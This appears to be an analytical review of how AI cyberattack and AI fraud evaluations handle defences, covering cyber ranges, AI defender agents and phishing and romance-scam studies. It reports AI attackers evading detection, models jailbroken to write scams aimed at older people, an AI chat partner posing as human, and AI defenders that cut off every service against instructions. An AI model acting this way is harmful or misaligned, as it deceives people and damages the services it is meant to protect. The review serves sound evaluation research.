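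A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal systems directly. AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first. Zero Energy was supposed to test the whole attack, including the break-in, but its result applies to an attacker who already has a foothold. The April verdict on The Last Ones had the same condition, but by design. Real attackers can get a foothold in other ways, such as tricking an employee, so the result is still relevant to companies with a well-protected perimeter. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

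**Cloud services and users.** The Zero Energy range ran entirely on its own machines, which AISI calls unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Those services might have stopped the models or given them another way in. The range also had no real users and none of the forgotten accounts and old equipment that build up in a working company, which probably made it harder to attack. Its small size left the models fewer weak points to find but also less to search through.

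The models had to recover one password, but did not have to stay in the network afterwards, steal anything or do any damage. Administrative control makes all of these easier, but the result does not demonstrate a complete attack.

The remaining differences may make the models look weaker than they are. The models worked without internet access or human help, and AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

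We cannot add these effects up, because nobody has measured them separately. The model usage needed to measure most of them would be cheap. At the median cost per run, twelve more GPT-6.2 Astra runs with one setting changed, such as password protection switched on, would cost about $2,000. Rebuilding the network for each variant would take more work, but we would then know the size of each effect instead of only listing it as a caveat.

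### What hardening changed

In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer be used to tell the most capable models apart. Zero Energy was a chance to see whether stronger defences would solve this problem.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate tasks. On simulated network attacks they averaged 100% and 94%, which would suggest that the two models were nearly equal. On Zero Energy, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Zero Energy was hardened, but it was also a much longer task than Irregular's, so hardening may not explain the whole gap. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

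However, the two best models both solved the range every time, so only speed and cost distinguished them. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's time and about two-fifths of the money. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

Irregular's results also suggest that testing against hardened systems measures only part of what an attacker needs. On tasks that involved evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Zero Energy separated these two models completely, but they were about equally good at staying hidden, at least on short exercises. Their results might have been closer on a range that ended the attack as soon as someone spotted it. AISI's plans in April included active monitoring and real-time incident response as well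 as protective software, but Zero Energy had only the software. Later experiments in which defenders respond fill some of this gap.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI thinks its test results support that rating. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" mentions hardened targets but does not require anyone to be watching them. Tests on a range with no defenders watching can therefore provide evidence that a model has reached that level, even though a company with a good security team might stop it.

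### RAND's trial with human attackers

AISI's cyber ranges test a model working alone. The randomised trial RAND ran for AISI tested whether a chatbot helps non-experts.

Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting a new vulnerability. Novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest chain, but most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant.

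A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the AI made no difference, because the trial could have missed a moderate effect. With at most about 79 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can reach about 16 percentage points, and it is wider for novices alone.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who gave up. If AI helped some weaker participants to finish slowly, this measure would understate its benefit. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped novices mainly through "onboarding", giving them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going, rather than by making them better at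 every task.

The defensive conditions were almost the reverse of Zero Energy's. The targets were passive and deliberately vulnerable, with almost no outside defences, but the chatbots kept their normal refusals. This puts the trial in the top right corner of the grid, where an ordinary customer attacks an unprotected target. The small measured uplift might be due to those refusals, the limits of 2025 chatbots, or participants not knowing what to ask. Only a third group using the same models without refusals could have shown how much the refusals mattered.

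RAND's follow-up makes the refusals a less convincing explanation for any similar result today. Sperisen and colleagues tested agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available. The agents solved every challenge from instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, despite whatever safeguards the public versions had.

In the follow-up, one model found traces of an earlier model's attack on the same target and used them to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning to companies that clean up only partly after a break-in. It also matters for testers, because a model that attacks a target nobody has reset faces weaker defences than the model before it. Few test reports mention whether testers reset the target between attacks.

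### What a passive target can establish

GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through Zero Energy with no security team present, so it probably would not have got through with one, given the same budget and instructions. Such a failure is reassuring only about the version and set-up that AISI tested, as the newer Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower showed.

A success supports a conclusion about networks in a similar state. The results from The Last Ones apply almost directly to small, unpatched and unmonitored networks. Zero Energy is more informative for a company with protective software but no security team, although the attackers there began with a foothold. For a company with a security team, both results show what an intruder could attempt, but not how far the intruder would get before someone intervened.

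Passive ranges are better suited to measuring change over time. AISI kept the same 32 steps while the models changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps at a fixed budget is due to the models. This comparison cannot show how fast the danger to real companies is growing, because their defences are also changing, and some now use AI.

None of these tests covers a skilled person working with a current model. RAND's participants were novices and technically minded people using chatbots from 2025, and the models on AISI's ranges worked alone. An expert could steer an agent away from dead ends and tell it to avoid detection, and the two together might do considerably better against a hardened network than either would alone.

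## What changes when a defender responds during the attack?

An active defender can reduce an attacker's chances by making the network harder to break into, or by spotting the attacker and cutting off access. In the earlier formula, hardening lowers *c* and detection raises *d*. Most tests with defenders change both at once, so a lower success rate does not show which of them mattered.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measures their combined effect by running the same attacks with and without AI defenders. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, worked with CYBER RANGES, which provides simulated networks for military and commercial exercises. The attacker in these comparisons was Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that customers can run on their own hardware.

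### Where the defender sits

The first two networks came from MHBench, an open-source collection, and had 6 and 30 machines with one flag on each. Every session lasted 60 minutes. The researchers placed defenders in three ways. In the first, a single defender guarded a chokepoint, a machine on a route the attacker might have to use. In the second, every machine had its own defender, and the defenders did not coordinate. In the third, one defender had full control of all the machines.

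| Defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One, on a chokepoint machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| One on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One in control of all machines | 0 | 0 |

Guarding one machine achieved little because the attacker could take another route. The small network had two web servers with the same flaw. When the defender secured one, the attacker broke in through the other and still reached all four databases. The large network had ten web servers with an identical flaw, so securing one left nine vulnerable. In another run, the defender guarded a database that the attacker never got near, whether or not there was a defence.

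When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing. This held in all eight combinations of two networks, two placements and two defending models, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The single defender that controlled everything was also cheap, costing $1.31 to $6.41 a session in model usage.

However, these results are stronger evidence about hardening than about responding. The defenders finished their first round of changes within 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker facing no defender needed 22 or 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The defenders had therefore closed the way in before there might have been an intrusion to respond to. A further condition, in which the defender makes its changes and is removed before the attack begins, would separate the two effects. If the attacker still captured no flags, the defender's response during the attack would have added no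 protection.

The small model alias2-mini defended as well as Opus 4.6, even though it captured no flags when attacking any of the eight MHBench networks the researchers tried. They conclude that small models can be competent defenders against leading ones, but the result could equally mean that locking down a simple network takes little skill.

### Percentages that flatter the defence

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* scores each defender by the percentage of flags that the attacker did not capture. The defender on the database machine scored 33% because the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, but the attacker also captured 20 with no defender. It never found the hidden connection to the last ten machines, and the ten flags there still count towards the defender's score. In the worst case, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, and the defender still scored 30%.

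Using the undefended attacker's results as the baseline fixes this. By that measure, the chokepoint defenders on the large network prevented at most 10% of the captures, and the database defender prevented none.

The headline claim is that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55% of what it was without a defender. The 55% comes from one of the professional scenarios described below, where the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11. The range leaves out the chokepoint runs, in which the attacker kept 67% of its captures on the small network and 90% to 105% on the large one. It also leaves out a professional run in which the small model defended and the attacker did as well as it would have with no defender.

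### Two professional scenarios

CYBER RANGES supplied two more realistic networks that are not public. The first imitates a technology company, and the second imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency with separate systems. On both networks, the defender knew the network layout, had the administrator passwords, and started 30 minutes before the attacker, who had to discover everything. The researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control of.

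| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
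| Healthcare and government | None, all sessions | About 48 h | All 15 |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

At the technology company, the Opus defender changed every password in the central account system but left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools, found the defender's password-change commands in the logs, and read a new administrator password from them. It then took control of the whole account system. The defence made the attack take almost three times as long, which could be valuable if a human team used the extra time.

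The fall from 11 machines to 6 is much weaker evidence, because the researchers compared the defended run with the better of two undefended runs. The other undefended run also ended at 6, partly because several workstations crashed.

The small model noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* calls this ten times faster, but these figures make it about six times faster.) It also removed malware left over from an earlier break-in, which Opus had missed. But it changed no passwords, and the attacker had copied the scrambled passwords of every account in under two hours. Four hours in, the defender switched off password logins on its own machine without setting up another way to log in, and locked itself out. The attacker ended up with 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

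In the healthcare and government scenario, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. This is the study's clearest case of a defender responding to an attack in progress, but the undefended attacker had much more time than the defended one. The undefended attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions, and it took over only 3 machines in the first four hours. The defended attacker had less than seven hours before the researchers stopped the run for lack of progress.

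The small model's run makes it harder to tell why Opus got a perfect score. The small model put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the network's firewalls, and it watched the internal network while the attack took place at the outer edge. The attacker still made no progress, because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. Since the attacker failed even against a defender that never noticed it, these existing protections may also explain part of Opus's score.

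The researchers ran each defended condition in these scenarios once, and they write that statistics are needed instead of single trials because results vary between runs. One failed attack is weak evidence that the next will fail, since even an attacker that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single attempt. The researchers also used the undefended sessions to try out different ways of organising the attacking agents, so the attacker was not held completely fixed.

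The attacker was noisy, which probably also helped the defenders. Its instructions were to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and wait 10 to 30 minutes between failed attempts. But it scanned ports and guessed passwords so often that in one run the defender counted 6,192 login attempts. The researchers conclude that their tests probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks. Asking this model for stealth does not seem to have made *n* small, though newer attackers may follow such instructions better.

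### Defending a network by shutting it down

On the 30-machine network, the defenders that stopped the attacker completely did so by blocking incoming traffic on every machine, which made every server unreachable. They did this despite instructions, in capital letters, that maintaining service was critical. They still received a perfect score because the scoring did not penalize lost service. Even the small reduction from 20 flags to 18 in a chokepoint run came from a defender that blocked all traffic to its web server, including its own connection.

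A working company could not accept this defence because its customers would immediately lose the service, a harm an attacker might have intended. The results for the 6-machine network do not measure whether ordinary users could still reach the web servers, so we cannot tell whether the defenders protected those services or also shut them off.

An earlier experiment from Alias Robotics shows how much the requirement to keep services running can change a result. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, entered AI agents in 23 attack-and-defence contests on the training platform Hack The Box. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and one to attack the other's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the platform checked throughout whether each machine's services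 still worked.

| What counts as success | Share of 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: fixed at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defence: fixed a weakness and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defence: all of the above, and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

By the loosest definition, defence was almost twice as successful as attack, a statistically significant difference. More than half of the defensive successes no longer counted when services also had to stay up. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings that had nothing to do with the weakness, such as those for remote login. The winning team captured a flag in only 3 of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other eight, the team whose services had stayed up more won.

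The data are too few to support Balassone and colleagues' reading of the stricter results as near-parity between attack and defence. Agents broke in 4 percentage points more often than they defended with services intact, but the margin of error runs from 14 points in favour of defence to 22 in favour of attack. The two tasks are also hard to compare, because defenders began with full control of their machine and attackers with only an address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes leaves little time for a long attack. The fall in defensive success from 54.3% to 23.9% is more useful than the comparison with attack, because both figures describe the same 46 teams under different definitions of success.

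### Putting a price on downtime

Requiring every service to stay up at all times is too strict for some attacks. Disconnecting one infected laptop may save a company, and most security teams would do it. A test can allow for this by penalizing downtime instead of forbidding it.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders that responded during an attack on a 37-machine network at a Swedish defence research agency. An automated tool had two hours to attack. The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. They were penalised for each action, according to how important the machine was, and for every machine the attacker controlled. One automated defender followed a fixed rule of acting on every alert, and others had learned by trial and error in a simulator.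 None of them was a language model. Five people with experience of reading security logs did the same job for comparison.

The table gives average costs, in the study's own units, when the attacker headed straight for one target and simulated staff were at work on the network.

| Defender | Damage from the attack | Cost of downtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Three human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
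| Best trained agent | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |

Every defender reduced the damage from the attack, and the fixed rule nearly halved it. But doing nothing had the lowest total cost, slightly below that of the human operators. A test that recorded only the attacker's success would have ranked the four options in the opposite order.

The ranking changed again when the attacker roamed more widely. The cost was then 10,875 for doing nothing, 8,597 for the best trained agent and 2,875 for two human operators. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but their advantage over the automated defenders came mainly from ignoring false alarms. Nyberg and colleagues also note that their network assigns a high cost to downtime. Against the focused attacker, the cost of attack damage would have to be about 30% higher for any of the automated defenders to be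 worth using.

The simulated staff sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines, and some of this looked like an attack. Against the focused attacker, their presence roughly doubled the total cost of the fixed rule, from 4,721 to 9,525. A range without ordinary users therefore makes an automated defender look more careful than it would be in an office. Leaving out users can also hold back the attacker. In the healthcare and government scenario, nobody was there to open the 21 booby-trapped emails the attacker sent.

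### Can an AI defender see the attack?

A defender can respond only to what it notices. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether five AI models could find signs of an attack in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The models had no hints and had to mark the exact time of each malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. None reached the pass mark of finding at least half of the malicious events in every category of attack technique.

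Jacobs, in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports a figure of 46% for Opus 4.6 from a later run of the same test with 11 models. This figure is an average across categories of technique, not a count of all events together, so it does not contradict the 3.8%. Simbian, which produced the benchmark, has a commercial interest in concluding that models need a specialised security product around them.

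A low detection rate can be enough to stop a noisy attacker. If detections were independent, a defender who noticed 3.8% of events would notice at least one of 20 events about 54% of the time. But one correct alert among many false ones may not lead anyone to act. The models also worked on recordings of attacks, so the test does not show whether they would have noticed an attack in time.

Models do far better when someone has already pointed them at the incident. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions from a security contest, most of them with background from earlier steps of the investigation. The best recent models scored between 84% and 94% of the points. Memory may explain some of that score, because the contest has been public since 2017 and models could answer some of the questions without seeing the logs. The models were also newer than those in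 the Simbian test. Realising that an incident is happening is a different task from answering questions about a known one, and an evaluator who uses such questions to measure detection will assume a defender that is far too strong.

Kassianik and colleagues also found that extra money helped attack more than defence. On hacking challenges, raising the budget per task from $0.80 to $2.10 increased DeepSeek v4 Flash's score from 76% to 86%. On the investigation questions, going from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. If this holds for live attacks, giving both sides a larger budget in a test would favour the attacker.

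How a defender receives information may matter more than which model it uses. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini a network's raw security logs during an attack and recorded what it would have done. Of the 469 actions it proposed, 18 were correct and 313 would have cut off the defender's own computer. When separate software first condensed the logs into a short list of suspicious accounts and machines, the same model proposed four actions, all correct. A stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, got none of 20 sampled decisions right when working from raw logs.

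Boboila and colleagues compared no defence, fixed rules, and fixed rules with a language model added. The rules alone fully contained three of the seven attacks, all of which left unmistakable traces. The language model helped when the evidence was ambiguous. In one attack, the attacker used a stolen administrator password to copy all the network's credentials, which resembles routine traffic between servers. The attacker stole all five protected files under the rules alone and none with the model added, a result that held in each of three runs. The attacker followed a script and did not adapt to the defence, so one that adapted could do better.

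For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of their own cloud research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access, and one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one, with sensors on the machines themselves, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions.

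The attacker behaved the same way in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the monitoring. In the formula, *d* was zero with the first product and above zero with the second. If an evaluation describes its target only as "monitored", readers can't tell which of these applies. The exercise measured only detection, so it does not show whether a security team would have acted on the alerts in time.

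### What a fair test has to hold fixed

How much of the network a defender controls has the largest measured effect. One well-defended machine among ten identical ones barely slowed the attacker. What the defender repairs comes next, and it mattered more than how quickly the defender noticed the attack. At the technology company, the small model saw the intruder first but lost everything, while the slower Opus defender gained eight hours by changing passwords. The third feature is restraint, the ability to leave healthy machines and harmless alerts alone.

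A report might use the term "an active defender" for defenders of different strengths. *ZERO-APT* (2026), a system that pits an attacking model against a defending one, defines three. The weakest defender has noisy logs and no detection rules. The middle one has clean logs and four rules, and the strongest also receives information about the attacker's usual methods. Testing against all three would show whether a conclusion depends on the defender's strength.

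A fair comparison gives the attacker the same model, instructions, starting access, budget and time in the defended and undefended runs. When an evaluation compares attackers, each should face a defender with the same head start and knowledge of the network. At least some runs should give the defender no head start, since few real companies know when an attack will begin. Evaluators should also state the rules of the exercise. In an early run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including its passwords, from a computer they shared. The researchers then separated the two and made the defender's machine off-limits, a protection that no real security team has.

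Ten sessions with one defender in control of all machines would cost at most about $64 in model usage for the defender. Ten failed attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, but they would be far more informative than a single failed attack.

Above all, the network has to keep working while the defender responds. A tester can simulate staff and customers during the attack and count a defence as successful only if they can still work. Where some disruption is reasonable, the penalty for it becomes another defensive condition. Boboila and colleagues cap the penalty at 20% of the score and do not penalise isolating a machine that the attacker has reached. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) deducts 10 points for isolating a healthy machine and awards 25 for protecting a critical one. A hospital and an accounting firm would set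 these values differently, so a tester should report the hours of lost service separately from the attacker's success rate and let readers weigh them.

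## Which defences are missing from studies of AI-enabled fraud?

Most studies of AI-enabled fraud have tested whether people fall for a message. They have switched off or left out the defences that come before that point, at the AI developer and email provider, and after it, at the bank. Fraud defences are spread across these three organisations and the victim, and no researcher controls all four. Defences against a cyberattack are easier to test because they sit inside one network, which a tester can copy.

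### From a prompt to a loss

A fraud has to get through six stages, and each has its own defences.

| Stage | What could stop the fraud |
|---|---|
| The model agrees to help | Refusals, account monitoring |
| The message arrives | Spam filters, checks on the sender, removal of fake accounts |
| The victim believes it | Warning labels, training, a call to the supposed sender |
| The victim acts | Browser warnings, a second login step |
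| The payment clears | Fraud checks, holds on unusual transfers |
| The money is not recovered | Recalled transfers, frozen accounts, police seizures |

A victim who believes every word of a scam loses nothing if the bank stops the transfer, so a test that measures only belief can't show how much money a model would help to steal.

### The 54% click rate

*Phishing* is fraud by message, in which the attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested spear phishing on 101 volunteers. They recruited the volunteers around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For half of the volunteers, an AI tool searched the web for personal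 information and wrote an email based on it.

| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person correcting it where needed | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people. The 54% for AI alone was 14 people out of 26, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

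Spam filters were running, but the researchers had worked around them. They first tried using real spam from their own inboxes as the ordinary scam email, but many email programs blocked it, so they reworded it until every program they tested accepted it. They also sent the emails in batches of 10 to avoid the filters. The 12% is therefore the click rate for a scam email that had been reworded to get past filters. Fewer people would have seen the original version, so fewer would have clicked.

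The click rates may also understate how often people who saw the emails clicked. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their $5 gift card within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others rarely check their email. Some of the emails may also have landed in junk folders, but the study did not track whether they reached the inbox.

Later citations can easily leave out these conditions. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites click rates of up to 54% for "AI-enabled phishing operations" and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns, and attributes them to industry reports. If these figures come from the experiment with 101 volunteers, as the match suggests, a result about emails that researchers had steered past the filters is being cited as a result about real criminal operations.

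### Lower click rates in other groups

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) involved 7,700 participants and found that AI-personalised emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones. The security vendor Phishing Tackle gives the rates as 10.0% for personalised AI emails, 3.7% for generic AI emails and 4.1% for generic emails that people wrote. The AI emails' advantage came from personalisation, since AI did no better than people at writing generic emails. Spear-phishing emails that people wrote by hand for a group of 100 had the highest click rate, at 24.2%.

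Even the personalised AI emails got less than a fifth of the 54% rate. The earlier volunteers had told the researchers their university and field, which helped the tool find the right person. They had also agreed to receive targeted emails, and many of the messages offered them research work.

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 9,129 employees of a large public university, including student workers. GPT-4 wrote about half of the emails and a communications professional wrote the rest. Of the people who received an AI email, 12.15% clicked the link and 5.38% entered data on the linked page. For the professional's emails, the figures were 10.92% and 4.77%.

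These emails bypassed the university's filters by design. In *lateral phishing*, the attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account, so the message may not pass through the filters that check outside mail. Bypassing the filters is therefore reasonable for this attack, but the results don't apply to an attacker who writes from outside. In a follow-up survey, 34 of the people who had entered data rated the internal address an average of 4.77 out of 5 as a reason for trusting the email.

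In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) found that several leading models would write scam messages aimed at older people if the request was worded in certain ways. They then sent 108 older volunteers in California one to three AI-written emails each, 268 in total. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, equivalent to 4.5% of the emails sent.

Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people as "compromised", but none had handed over a password or money. The study does not report what spam filters did with the emails. It also had no comparison group that received scam emails written without AI, so it measures how often these emails worked but not uplift. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

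### With the filter on

The university's records give some idea of what its filters would have done. Over 60 days, the filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts and missed 934 that led to incidents, or about 5%. Over 90 days, they blocked about 752,000 phishing emails, and the university removed another 41,000 after delivery, also about 5%.

If 5% of AI-written emails from outside got through filters, the click rate would fall from 12.15% to about 0.6% of emails sent, and the rate of entering data would fall from 5.38% to about 0.3%. These estimates are rough because the 5% figure excludes phishing that nobody noticed, and AI-written emails may evade filters more often than the average phishing email. The university could have checked this by sending a second batch from an outside address through its normal filters.

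Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, tested whether AI helps phishing emails evade filters. They sent 600 legitimate and 600 phishing emails to Gmail accounts, and Gmail sorted 96.8% of them correctly. After GPT-4o reworded the phishing emails to remove urgent language, deadlines and sums of money, Gmail's accuracy fell to 88.0%. The accuracy of Proofpoint, a commercial filter, fell from 96.2% to 88.6%.

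The legitimate emails had not changed, so Gmail's 106 extra mistakes must all have been phishing emails that it let through. It therefore missed between 18% and 24% of the reworded phishing. At that rate, the university's unfiltered rate of 12.15% would fall to between 2% and 3%, which is still several times the estimate based on the university's own filters. On a second collection of longer scam emails, Gmail's accuracy fell less, from 97.9% to 92.0%.

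Chen and colleagues tested ten more detectors, and nine did worse on AI-written emails than on human-written ones. SecureNet had the best score on human-written emails, 0.78, but scored only 0.53 on AI-written ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that AI-written phishing is always harder to detect, because the two sets of emails also differed in other ways. The detectors worked mainly from the text, while a deployed filter can also use information about the sender and delivery.

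A more controlled comparison changed only the model that wrote the emails. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing emails that DeepSeek wrote, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. An evaluation that says only that "a spam filter was running" therefore omits which filter it was, which may determine the result.

AI can also filter phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 363 phishing emails were, and it caught 97.25% of them, missing ten. Their published rates imply that all ten were everyday phishing emails from existing collections, and that Claude flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails the volunteers had received. More than half of those volunteers had clicked the link.

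| The 51 AI-written emails | Result |
|---|---|
| Researchers steer them past the filters | 28 people click |
| Claude screens them first, at a 50% suspicion threshold | None would arrive |

The second row comes from a desk test, not a working mail system. Claude raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which no company could accept. Heiding and Lermen also point out that attackers can use the same models to test a message and rewrite it until it passes.

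### A week of conversation

Some frauds depend on a long relationship instead of one email. In a *romance-baiting* scam, the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people texted two partners for a week. The participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%.

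That is about ten people agreeing to the AI's request and four to the human's. Since everyone met both partners, the significance test depends on how many people agreed to only one of the requests. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. The evidence on trust is firmer, as participants rated the AI clearly higher on a combined trust score (p = 0.007).

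The experiment did not let participants ignore a stranger, which is probably the defence that stops most of these scams. The researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so nobody could just delete the first message. The experiment also involved no money. The human partners had six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's experience, which may have made the AI look more effective by comparison. On the other hand, most participants came from a university community and were probably harder to fool than typical victims.

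Gressel and colleagues tested content filters separately, on 250 invented week-long conversations that stopped before any request for money. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of online shopping scams, but only 2% of the romance conversations. A filter that reads one message at a time has little to detect in a friendly chat. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance conversations, but every time for the wrong reason. In one case, it flagged a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment.

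The models' safeguards have changed since the study. In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), Anthropic responds that the study used a model from early 2025 that is no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the company's simulated romance scams. The researchers reply that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the investment pitch, and that a human scammer could take over the pitch. In their own retest, Opus 5 admitted to being an AI when told that deceiving people was unethical, but never when simply asked whether it was a bot.

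### After the click

The studies with human participants stop at different stages, and none of them reaches a bank.

| Study | Model agrees | Message arrives | Victim believes | Victim acts | Payment and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Researchers reworded refused requests | Researchers avoided the filters | Tested | Not tested | Assumed |
| Bethany and colleagues | Requests looked like ordinary work | Emails bypassed the filters | Tested | Tested, up to entering data | Not tested |
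| Heiding and Lermen | Tested | Filters not reported | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gressel and colleagues | One instruction made the AI pose as human | Participants had agreed to chat | Tested | Tested with a harmless app | Not tested |

The only evidence about bank checks in these four studies is an anecdote. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the study of older volunteers told the researchers that he had recently fallen for a real scam, and that his bank had declined the payment. We can't infer from one case how often banks decline such payments, or whether they would do so less often if an AI had coached the victim.

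Studies offer a little more evidence about the steps just after a click. At the university, 44% of those who clicked on an AI-written email then entered data. Bethany and colleagues also cite earlier work by Oest and colleagues on real phishing campaigns, in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. The victims' banks had real checks in place, but the campaigns predate modern AI.

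A hypothetical example shows how much these later stages could matter. Only the two click rates are real, and they come from the experiment with 101 volunteers. One attacker sends 1,000 AI-written emails, and another sends 1,000 ordinary scam emails.

| Stage | Share that gets through | AI-written | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gets past the filter | 10% | 100 | 100 |
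| Victim clicks | 54% or 12% | 54 | 12 |
| Victim approves a payment | 20% | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Bank lets it through | 50% | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Nobody recovers the money | 80% | 4.3 | 0.96 |

The loss rate is now 0.43%, about 125 times smaller than the 54% click rate. If each payment is $1,000, then 1,000 AI-written emails cost their victims about $4,300 in total. Assuming that every email arrived and every click led to a loss would have given an estimate of $540,000.

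AI-written scam emails are still 4.5 times as effective as ordinary ones, because the other defences stop the same share of both. In practice, the shares may differ. If the filter stopped 98% of ordinary emails but only 90% of AI-written ones, the AI-written emails would be more than 22 times as effective. A study that bypasses the filter can therefore overstate the losses while understating AI's advantage.

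In this example the filter reduces the loss most, since it removes nine emails in ten. In a real estimate, the stage we know least about matters most, because doubling the share that gets through any stage doubles the final loss. The filter tests above suggest that between 5% and 24% of phishing gets through, a factor of about five. Click rates on AI-written emails range from 3.7% to 54%, a factor of about 15. Heiding and colleagues try values from 0.6% to 7.9% for the chance that a click leads to a payoff, a factor of 13, but they borrowed those values from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible estimates for fraud. The true range could be much wider, so this is probably the stage we know least about.

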